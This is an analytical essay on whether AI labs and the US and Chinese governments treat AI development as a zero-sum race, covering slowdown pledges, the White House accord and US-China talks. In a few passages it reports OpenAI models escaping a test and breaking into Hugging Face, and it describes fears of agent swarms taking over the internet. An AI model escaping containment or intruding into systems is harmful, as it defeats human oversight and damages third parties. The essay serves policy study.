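Several companies' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause.

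These clauses rest on the idea that if a rival has already made the world more dangerous, one more unsafe model adds little danger. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a terrorist who can use one unprotected model gains little from a second. It is much less convincing for models that escape human control. If each of two unsafe models independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the total risk from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent. OpenAI's promise to check the overall risk would cover this case if the company judged that risk honestly while losing customers.

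A company could adopt a clause like OpenAI's without holding a zero-sum belief. In the stag hunt, a player without that belief also stops holding back when she thinks her rival has started to race. But the clause only lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless, and doesn't commit it to tighten them when a rival is careful. A company that wanted to reward restraint as well as protect itself would have made that commitment too.

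Anthropic went further in February 2026. It replaced a binding commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outstripped its safety controls with a nonbinding framework, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. Anthropic argued in the new policy's introduction that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

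A company facing a first-mover problem would write that separation into its policy. A company with a zero-sum belief would have no reason to recommend that everyone take precautions together, unless it thought nobody would follow the advice. But a pause would also have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, and a company that only wanted the money could have given the same explanation. We can't tell from the policy alone which reason Anthropic had. Its response when rivals later showed an interest in slowing down is better evidence.

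A dispute with the Pentagon that month showed how fragile solidarity between AI companies can be when there is a contract to win. Frontier Voices' *Competition* describes how officials blacklisted Anthropic because it insisted on limits to the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines, and 70 employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Altman then made his own deal with the Pentagon the same week. The deal may not reflect a zero-sum belief, because a contract that one supplier loses and another picks up is in fact close to zero-sum. The Pentagon also offered OpenAI terms that it had refused Anthropic, so Altman could argue that he had kept to the red lines.

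### The campaign to slow down

The Hugging Face break-in helped start a much larger test. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. They wanted government help to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

By the end of that day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 worked elsewhere. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, but most signatories can't commit their companies to anything. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they thought their employers or colleagues would disapprove.

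The statement is still evidence against a shared zero-sum belief, because people who held that belief would have no use for a tool that slows everybody. But signing it required little of the signatories. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause and were worried about how the technology was advancing. They wanted the option of slowing down later, with help from a third party.

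According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He told reporters that pacing development as models get more capable was "in everyone's interest", which is a clear denial of zero-sum belief. But he spoke days after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, so he would have wanted to sound cooperative whatever he believed.

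Legislators soon increased the pressure, calling on all frontier laboratories in a New York State Assembly (2026) letter of 4 September to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework, with third parties to verify it.

Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. In January he had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

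He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever the others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

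According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his essay within nine hours. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but the details needed work.

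If all four leaders had seen AI as a zero-sum contest, at least one of them would probably have attacked the proposal as a competitor's trick. None did so that day. But they had other reasons to agree. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were begging to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Hassabis and Altman also agreed only with the general direction, and nobody had yet specified how much to slow down.

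### Objections, lawyers and a White House accord

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, repeated the argument that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was an election trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour.

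Sacks was right to ask for deeds, but his test doesn't distinguish cynics from people with a first-mover problem, because both would refuse to slow down alone. Only the cynics would also refuse, or try to get out of it, if all the companies had to slow down together.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also objected. Nvidia sells the chips that most laboratories use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales even if it helped every laboratory. That interest is enough to explain his position, however he sees rivals.

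Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, draws attention to Anthropic's interests. Amodei's company was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. The leader has the least to lose from a shared slowdown, and a company about to go public can benefit from looking responsible. These interests are a good reason to discount Amodei's essay, but they don't explain why Altman and Musk, who were behind, supported a plan that might have kept them behind.

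Altman, by contrast, said in an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This decision may have sacrificed less money for safety than it seemed to, since by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

An antitrust suit followed on 18 September. Competition law is the best alternative explanation for why the companies have made so few direct agreements with one another. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a deal between laboratories to train models more slowly could look very much like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

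The legal risk also helps explain the form of the companies' commitments. The July signatories addressed their request to the government. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first of his steps, which it could take alone, and left the second for later. The companies made their broadest joint commitment at the White House. Cautious lawyers would have recommended all of these choices, even if every chief executive had been eager to cooperate.

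That joint commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

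A company could adopt all four layers without telling a competitor anything, so a leader with a strong zero-sum belief could comfortably have signed. Refusing in front of the president would also have been awkward. Only the regular meetings clearly require rivals to help one another. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang, who also signed, said that trust and innovation were not in conflict.

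### Whether anything slowed down

Eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei partly answered Sacks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Anthropic used the time mainly to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had forced the delay.

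He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it risked losing almost half of it. It had no promise that rivals would do the same, which makes this the largest competitive risk in the record and the strongest evidence against a zero-sum belief about American rivals.

Even this evidence has a weakness. Securing the weights makes it harder for a competitor or a foreign government to steal the model, so a chief executive who saw the race as completely zero-sum would also want that security in place before the company had a valuable model. Outsiders don't know how much of the six weeks went to security and how much to alignment.

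Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but if investors like caution, a company doesn't give up much by being cautious.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless, and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

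Häggström optimistically supposes that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away. Over six generations, the voluntary 14-day wait would add at most 84 days, and the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add between 12 and 18 months. Amodei wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. By that standard, the voluntary wait is far too short, but the legal one might just be long enough.

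Anthropic is prepared to wait two weeks alone and says it would wait two or three months if the law bound everyone. A company with a first-mover problem would behave this way. A zero-sum belief by itself would give Anthropic no reason to want the longer wait, unless it expected to gain on its rivals. It might expect that, since a leader loses little by pausing if everyone else must pause too.

Development as a whole doesn't seem to have slowed. On the day OpenAI signed the White House accord, it launched a long list of products meant to make AI more independent. At the end of November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "now everything is happening faster". In Gan's model of three laboratories, a common rule lengthened the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69. Anthropic's six weeks would be less than 3 per cent of those 51 additional months.

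Some of the slowing in 2026 had nothing to do with the companies' beliefs. Nolan reports that the government had Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An analyst who looked only at release dates could easily mistake these delays for voluntary restraint.

### One leader, two kinds of rival

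In a single essay, Amodei calls for American laboratories to cooperate with one another and for the United States to stay ahead of China. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", because if they slow down more than that, China's projects will pull ahead and endanger national security.

This means the size of the lead limits how much time American companies can spend on safety. If they are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months. Export controls that set China back by another three months would give them three more. So slowing down at home and holding China back are parts of the same plan, even though one looks cooperative and the other hostile.

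Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues for the second part, recommending that America and its allies "decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Amodei talks differently about American competitors. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy the practices. If he saw his American rivals' gains as Anthropic's losses, he would keep quiet about what attracted the recruits and go on hiring his rivals' best candidates.

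Amodei may overestimate how well this works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. But Amodei's intent is what matters here, and he is trying to make his rivals better at something.

A general zero-sum mindset does not explain his position well, because in the same year he describes one set of rivals as partners in safety and another as a danger to contain. If he holds a zero-sum belief, it depends on which rivals he is considering.

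Amodei's view of China isn't purely zero-sum either. A leader who thought anything good for China was bad for America would reject the third step of the plan. In November, Amodei still favoured coordination with China on AI safety, while "holding the line on export controls". He seems to think the two countries share an interest in preventing accidents but are in conflict over who has the most powerful models.

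In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how large the lead would have to be, or how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Until we know, we can't say how much of Amodei's position is an accurate reading of a real conflict. His position also reflects distrust, since he stresses how hard it would be to verify that China was complying.

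### Scoring the record

The table sets each case against what a strong zero-sum belief would lead us to expect.

| Case | Prediction | Outcome | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum exchanges | Members share almost nothing | They share a narrow range of flaws and threats | Antitrust law; the material is cheap to give away |
| Cross-tests, 2025 | Both companies refuse | Both took part and published results that flattered the other | Reputation; the models were already public |
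| OpenAI's clause, April 2025 | OpenAI won't let a rival gain from being careless | OpenAI may loosen its safeguards, with conditions | First-mover problem |
| Anthropic's policy change, February 2026 | Anthropic rejects even a common pause | It dropped its promise to pause alone and recommended common precautions | First-mover problem; revenue |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Staff oppose tools for slowing everyone | More than 1,100 signed on the first day | Fear after the Hugging Face break-in; signing was cheap |
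| Replies to Amodei, September 2026 | Rivals attack the plan as a trick | Three rival leaders endorsed it | Threat of regulation; no details to object to |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies accept only duties that don't help rivals | Mostly internal controls, plus regular meetings | Pressure from the president; antitrust law |
| Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 | Companies refuse to share an evaluator | METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic | Fear of incidents; hope of avoiding stricter laws |
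| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No company gives up part of its lead alone | A delay of at least six weeks | Protection against theft; approval from investors |
| Amodei's policy on China | Hold China back and refuse to cooperate | Export controls, along with an attempt at safety coordination | Distrust; a real security conflict |

The cross-tests, the shared evaluator and Anthropic's delay are the clearest evidence against the hypothesis as a description of how American laboratories see each other, because in each case a company gave a rival an opportunity it could have withheld. The July statement and the replies to Amodei are weaker evidence against it, because they are only statements and the speakers had much to gain from making them.

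OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's change of policy fit the hypothesis, but they fit the first-mover problem at least as well. The accord is consistent with almost any explanation. Only the policy on China looks much like what we would expect from a zero-sum belief, and only in part.

Anthropic is involved in nine of the ten cases, and much of the evidence about motives comes from essays by its chief executive. The record contains far less about Google, Meta and xAI, so the belief could be strong at any of them even if it is weak at Anthropic.

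The public record also leaves out most refusals. Two companies that test each other's models both publish a report, but if a chief executive turns down a joint test, usually nobody outside the two companies finds out. Suppose companies accepted three proposals last year and rejected thirty. An outsider would see only the three examples of cooperation and might conclude that zero-sum beliefs were rare. The Frontier Model Forum or an evaluator such as METR could correct this by publishing how many joint projects companies had proposed and how many they had declined, without naming the companies.

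The best way to distinguish between the explanations would be to offer companies a common, verified slowdown with legal protection from antitrust claims. A company that refused could no longer blame the law or the danger of slowing down first, and would have to explain what else it stood to lose. No government had made that offer by early December 2026.

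## Compare the belief with what governments have done

Antitrust law doesn't stop the United States and China from agreeing to limit AI, so their leaders can't use it as an excuse for not cooperating, as company heads can. But national leaders have better reasons to see the contest as zero-sum, because one country may someday use its gains against the other in a war.

A president who counted everything good for China as equally bad for America would see no value in a safety measure that helped both countries equally, even if America gave up nothing for it. He would also block any chip sale that helped China more than it helped America. A president who counted only part of China's gain as a loss would accept some measures and refuse others. The measures the two governments have accepted, and what they gave up for them, therefore matter more than whether they talk.

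### The talks stop and start again

The United States and China decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI and met in Geneva the following May. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. This mismatch may partly explain the results. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Delegations with such different aims can achieve little even if neither sees the other's gain as its own loss.

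That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, which Asia Society published before the next talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. Both remained free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear command systems. A commentary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and points out that both sides might benefit from some uses.

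Official talks then lapsed. The Geneva channel ended with the change of president, mainly because of who had staffed it, according to Asia Society. But the two sides hadn't held a second round in the last eight months of Biden's term either, so Trump's election can't explain the whole gap. A person who urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue recalls in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the team was "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. A government that doesn't think AI is dangerous sees no shared danger to discuss, whatever it believes about China, so the lack of talks in 2025 is poor evidence of zero-sum thinking.

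Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's new Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks.

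The talks took place in September, 28 months after Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held them as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. Expectations were low, and an analyst quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

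### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. The two governments then published separate statements in which they committed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text refers to AI and promises the exchange "in November 2026".

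The incident channel could be valuable. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have thought it was an American attack. A prompt call from Washington could have prevented a dangerous mistake, provided the officials believed it.

But nearly two months after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for an alert is also unclear, so if a Chinese laboratory briefly lost control of a model and then recovered it, its government might reasonably decide that the incident was not serious enough to report.

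The published commitments don't limit the capabilities of AI models or the computing power used to train them, and they don't provide for inspections or a slowdown. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

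### Whether the November dialogue took place

Public reports don't show whether the two governments held a formal round of the dialogue in November. Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying on 10 November that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but "we don't have anything to announce". Bessent said the same day that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

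Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump opposing global regulation and Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on his remarks, does not mention a separate round of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods.

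The technical conversations or the summit itself could count as the exchange the Americans promised "by November". The Chinese wording is stricter, but a discussion between the two presidents on 19 November might meet it too. Either way, the pledge on military AI is the only clear result.

Bessent first said the pledge meant that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A missile-defence system that fires by itself would break the first version but probably not the second. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is nearly impossible to check because outsiders can't tell whether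 an officer considered a strike carefully or just approved the software's recommendation.

### Trump's words and Trump's decisions

Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads on AI "wins", a belief that would make cooperation with the runner-up look pointless. Yet he agreed to the channel and the military pledge, and in December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds.

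The chip decision is the most surprising of the three for a president with a strong zero-sum belief, because the chips can help Chinese laboratories compete. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batch of chips earns America $4 billion and is worth $8 billion more to the Chinese buyers than they pay. A president weighing just these two gains would approve the sale only if he counted each dollar of China's gain as a loss of less than 50 cents.

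But he may have had other reasons. Chinese companies that can buy good American chips have less incentive to develop their own, so a president could see the contest as zero-sum and still approve the sale, expecting it to hold China back in the long run. He might also have wanted Nvidia's goodwill, the government's share of the money, or something to trade for Chinese rare earths. Before the May summit, observers watching for a deal on chips debated whether Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would join the American delegation. According to an account from Fudan University, he boarded the president's plane during a stop in Alaska.

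Later decisions were stricter. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, which he called a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. This combination resembles Amodei's policy on China. However, the restrictions also came during a scandal over Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy (Huang disputes the allegation), so officials may have wanted to look tough.

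Inferring one person's belief from a whole government's decisions is also risky. Bessent talked about differences between the Treasury and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, then played them down by saying everyone was following Trump's instructions. If officials disagree about chips, a licence approved one month and a restriction announced another may reflect who won each argument, and Trump's view could have stayed the same.

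Bessent's comments are a clearer example of someone seeing some issues as zero-sum and others not. He argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". He was defending an agreement his own side had just made, so he had an incentive to describe it as harmless. Still, his distinction makes sense, because keeping a human in charge of a major attack protects both countries from a war that neither wants.

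### China's calls for cooperation

Chinese leaders talk about mutual gain far more than American leaders do. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide.

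State media have been less friendly. According to ABC News, the newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper was responding to the head of a private company, not to an offer from the American government, but its response appeared only about ten days before Xi's visit.

One government could sincerely send both messages, though they may seem inconsistent. Amodei did propose keeping advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety, so calling the essay containment is partly accurate. A Chinese official who wanted a safety agreement could object to China being held back as part of it, just as an American official would if China proposed the reverse.

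The friendly language also serves China's interests, because China is behind in advanced chips and could catch up more easily if countries did not guard against each other. Officials on both sides make accusations that support policies they already favour. American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the capabilities of American models, and Chinese officials accuse the United States of trying to monopolise the industry.

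China's chip purchases are more informative than its speeches. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. If he is right, they are giving up useful computing power now to depend less on the United States later. That suggests fear of being cut off, which is a form of distrust. It doesn't show that China's leaders think America's gains are China's losses, because a government without that belief would have made the same choice if it expected new American restrictions.

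### Why a shallow agreement is easy to explain

If the incident channel helps both countries equally, accepting it rules out only the extreme form of the belief. A leader who counted nine-tenths of the rival's gain as a loss would still see a small net benefit.

Mutual restraint is much harder to accept. In the stag hunt worked out earlier, a leader who counts half of the rival's gain as a loss will race even if the rival is certain to hold back, so she would accept the channel but refuse a slowdown. A leader with no zero-sum belief would make the same choices if she put the chance of Chinese restraint at 50 per cent. She needs that chance to be at least 67 per cent before she holds back herself, but she loses almost nothing by accepting a channel that China never uses.

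That second leader's problem is verification. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they cannot easily tell from outside whether the computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. If neither government can detect cheating, both may refuse limits they want. A channel for warnings avoids this problem because it sets no limits that need to be verified.

Domestic politics would lead to the same outcome. Trump has told voters that regulating AI could let China overtake America, so he would have trouble defending a treaty that slowed American companies. A channel lets him answer people who are worried about AI without giving his critics a concession to attack. Xi doesn't face elections, but he wanted to show that China could keep good relations with Washington while hosting a major summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,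 tech disputes linger*). An agreement with few details served that purpose well.

AI may also have been a minor item in a larger trade negotiation. The September talks on AI took place inside the trade consultations, and the summit produced a two-month extension of the trade truce and a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. A consultant told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a deal could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Negotiators who cared mainly about soybeans and rare earths might have added an AI channel to have one more result to announce. But alarm over Mythos had revived interest in AI talks before the May summit, so trade is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AI may simply have been discussed in the trade consultations because they were the only regular meetings still working.

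Finally, the two governments may have judged correctly that their interests conflict. In *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent tells a New York audience that "our interests will not always coincide". A government that fears falling behind militarily has a good reason to refuse a limit on AI, but not to refuse a warning about an accident.

### What the Soviet comparison shows

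Governments that expected far worse of each other have accepted mutual restraint. American and Soviet leaders each thought the other's system threatened their own, and they competed for allies on every continent, but they still agreed to limit their nuclear weapons.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed the next June to set up a hotline. That August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviets would accept at most three.

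In 1972, nine years after the hotline, the SALT I agreement set the first limits on long-range missiles. It froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. American leaders could accept the smaller number because they had more bombers and were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. An American negotiator who considered only which side had more launchers would have refused the agreement.

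Three conditions helped make this possible. Each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, so a few hundred extra missiles would not have brought victory. A companion treaty limited missile defences, which kept both countries vulnerable and made a first strike less tempting. Each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, without having to trust the other. In 1983, satellites revealed a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

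The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, while mostly keeping to limits that satellites could check. The Shenzhen pledge on military AI is closer to the convention, which satellites couldn't check.

Soviet and American leaders limited particular weapons while still seeing the wider struggle as a contest, so American and Chinese leaders may not have to give up that view to agree on limits. But AI seems harder to limit than missiles were. A missile silo has one use and stays where it is, while a data centre can train a new model one week and serve customers the next. Missiles earn no revenue, so no company lost customers when their number was frozen. Missiles also don't help design better missiles, whereas an AI lead may grow as AI takes over more of the research.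 If it does, a slight lead could be worth much more than a few hundred extra warheads were.

Another difference is that AI companies now release several generations of models in the two and a half years that the SALT I talks took. The SALT I agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries kept adding warheads to the missiles they had. A limit on AI chips could fail in the same way if companies found ways to train more capable models on the same number of chips.

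### How much two governments can show about cause

In AI, one pair of rival governments matters most, and there have been only a handful of decisions over three years. That is too little data to compare pairs whose leaders held strong zero-sum beliefs with pairs whose leaders didn't. Comparing the decisions with one another is still informative, because some were about measures that would have affected the race much more than others.

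| Measure | Can the other side check it? | Effect on who leads in AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Hardly | Almost none | Affirmed, November 2024 |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Little to check | Almost none | Agreed, September 2026 |
| Humans involved in major military action | Hardly | Small | Agreed, November 2026, according to Bessent |
| Sale of H200 chips to China | Sales yes, uses less so | Moderate | Allowed with a licence |
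| Sale of more advanced chips to China | Sales yes, uses less so | Large | Barred |
| Common limit on AI development | Partly | Large | Not agreed |

The ratings are rough, but the outcomes follow the third column better than the second. Both governments accepted pledges that nobody can check, so a lack of verification doesn't by itself stop them from agreeing. They accepted measures that would hardly change who is ahead, while the measures that would change it most are barred or not agreed. We would expect this pattern if leaders' decisions depend on how much the rival stands to gain.

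That pattern would appear whether leaders exaggerated the conflict, judged it correctly or just wanted to stay ahead. Verification may also matter more than it appears to in the table, because governments need it most for agreements that one of them could gain by breaking.

A second piece of evidence is that the US and China held no official AI talks in 2025 but did in 2026, though Trump and Xi were in power in both years. Trump was still saying in September 2026 that the leader in AI wins. If his words reflect his belief, that belief didn't change and can't explain why his government joined the talks. The most obvious explanation is fear of the technology after Mythos appeared. In terms of the race models, the officials may have raised their estimate of the shared danger without changing their minds about the rival.

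This is only a plausible reading. The trade truce, the approaching elections and the Hugging Face break-in could each have contributed to the September agreement, and there are more possible causes than decisions to test them on. Trump may also have changed his beliefs privately while keeping the slogan. Records of what he and Xi asked for and turned down would help, but governments usually keep them secret for decades.

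As with the companies, an offer would provide evidence sooner. One government could publicly propose to the other a small limit that both could check and that would leave their relative positions unchanged. A refusal might still be due to domestic politics, but it would have fewer possible causes than the refusals so far.

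## Reduce the belief or design agreements that survive it

If a leader overestimates how much her rival's gains hurt her side, the remedy is to correct her belief. If her estimate is accurate, the payoffs need to change, because persuasion won't make a bad deal good. If nobody can tell whether it is accurate, it makes sense to choose cooperation that is worthwhile either way.

Many disputes about AI fall into the third group, where simple arithmetic can help. Suppose a measure gives her side a gain of g and the rival r, and her side loses w for each unit the rival gains. The measure is then worth g − wr to her side, so she should accept it if w is below g/r. She only needs to know whether the highest plausible w is below that limit. The table uses invented gains and assumes that estimates of w run from 0.1 to 0.6.

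| Measure | Own gain | Rival's gain | Pays if w is below | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about an escaped model | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Accept |
| Joint work on inspection tools | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | Accept |
| Joint tests of dangerous abilities | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | Unclear, so narrow the terms |
| Sharing a new training method | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | Refuse |

The rival will apply the same test. If w is 0.6 for both sides, both will accept a measure only if neither gains more than 1.67 times as much as the other. If w is 0.9, the limit is 1.11 times. An agreement meant to survive strong zero-sum beliefs therefore has to divide the gains almost equally, even if a more unequal agreement would create more in total.

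A government also has to judge whether its rival is greedy or insecure. According to Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024), the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but an insecure one is harder to handle. Threats may confirm an insecure rival's fears, but reassurance may encourage a rival to take more if it is greedy.

### Methods for correcting the belief

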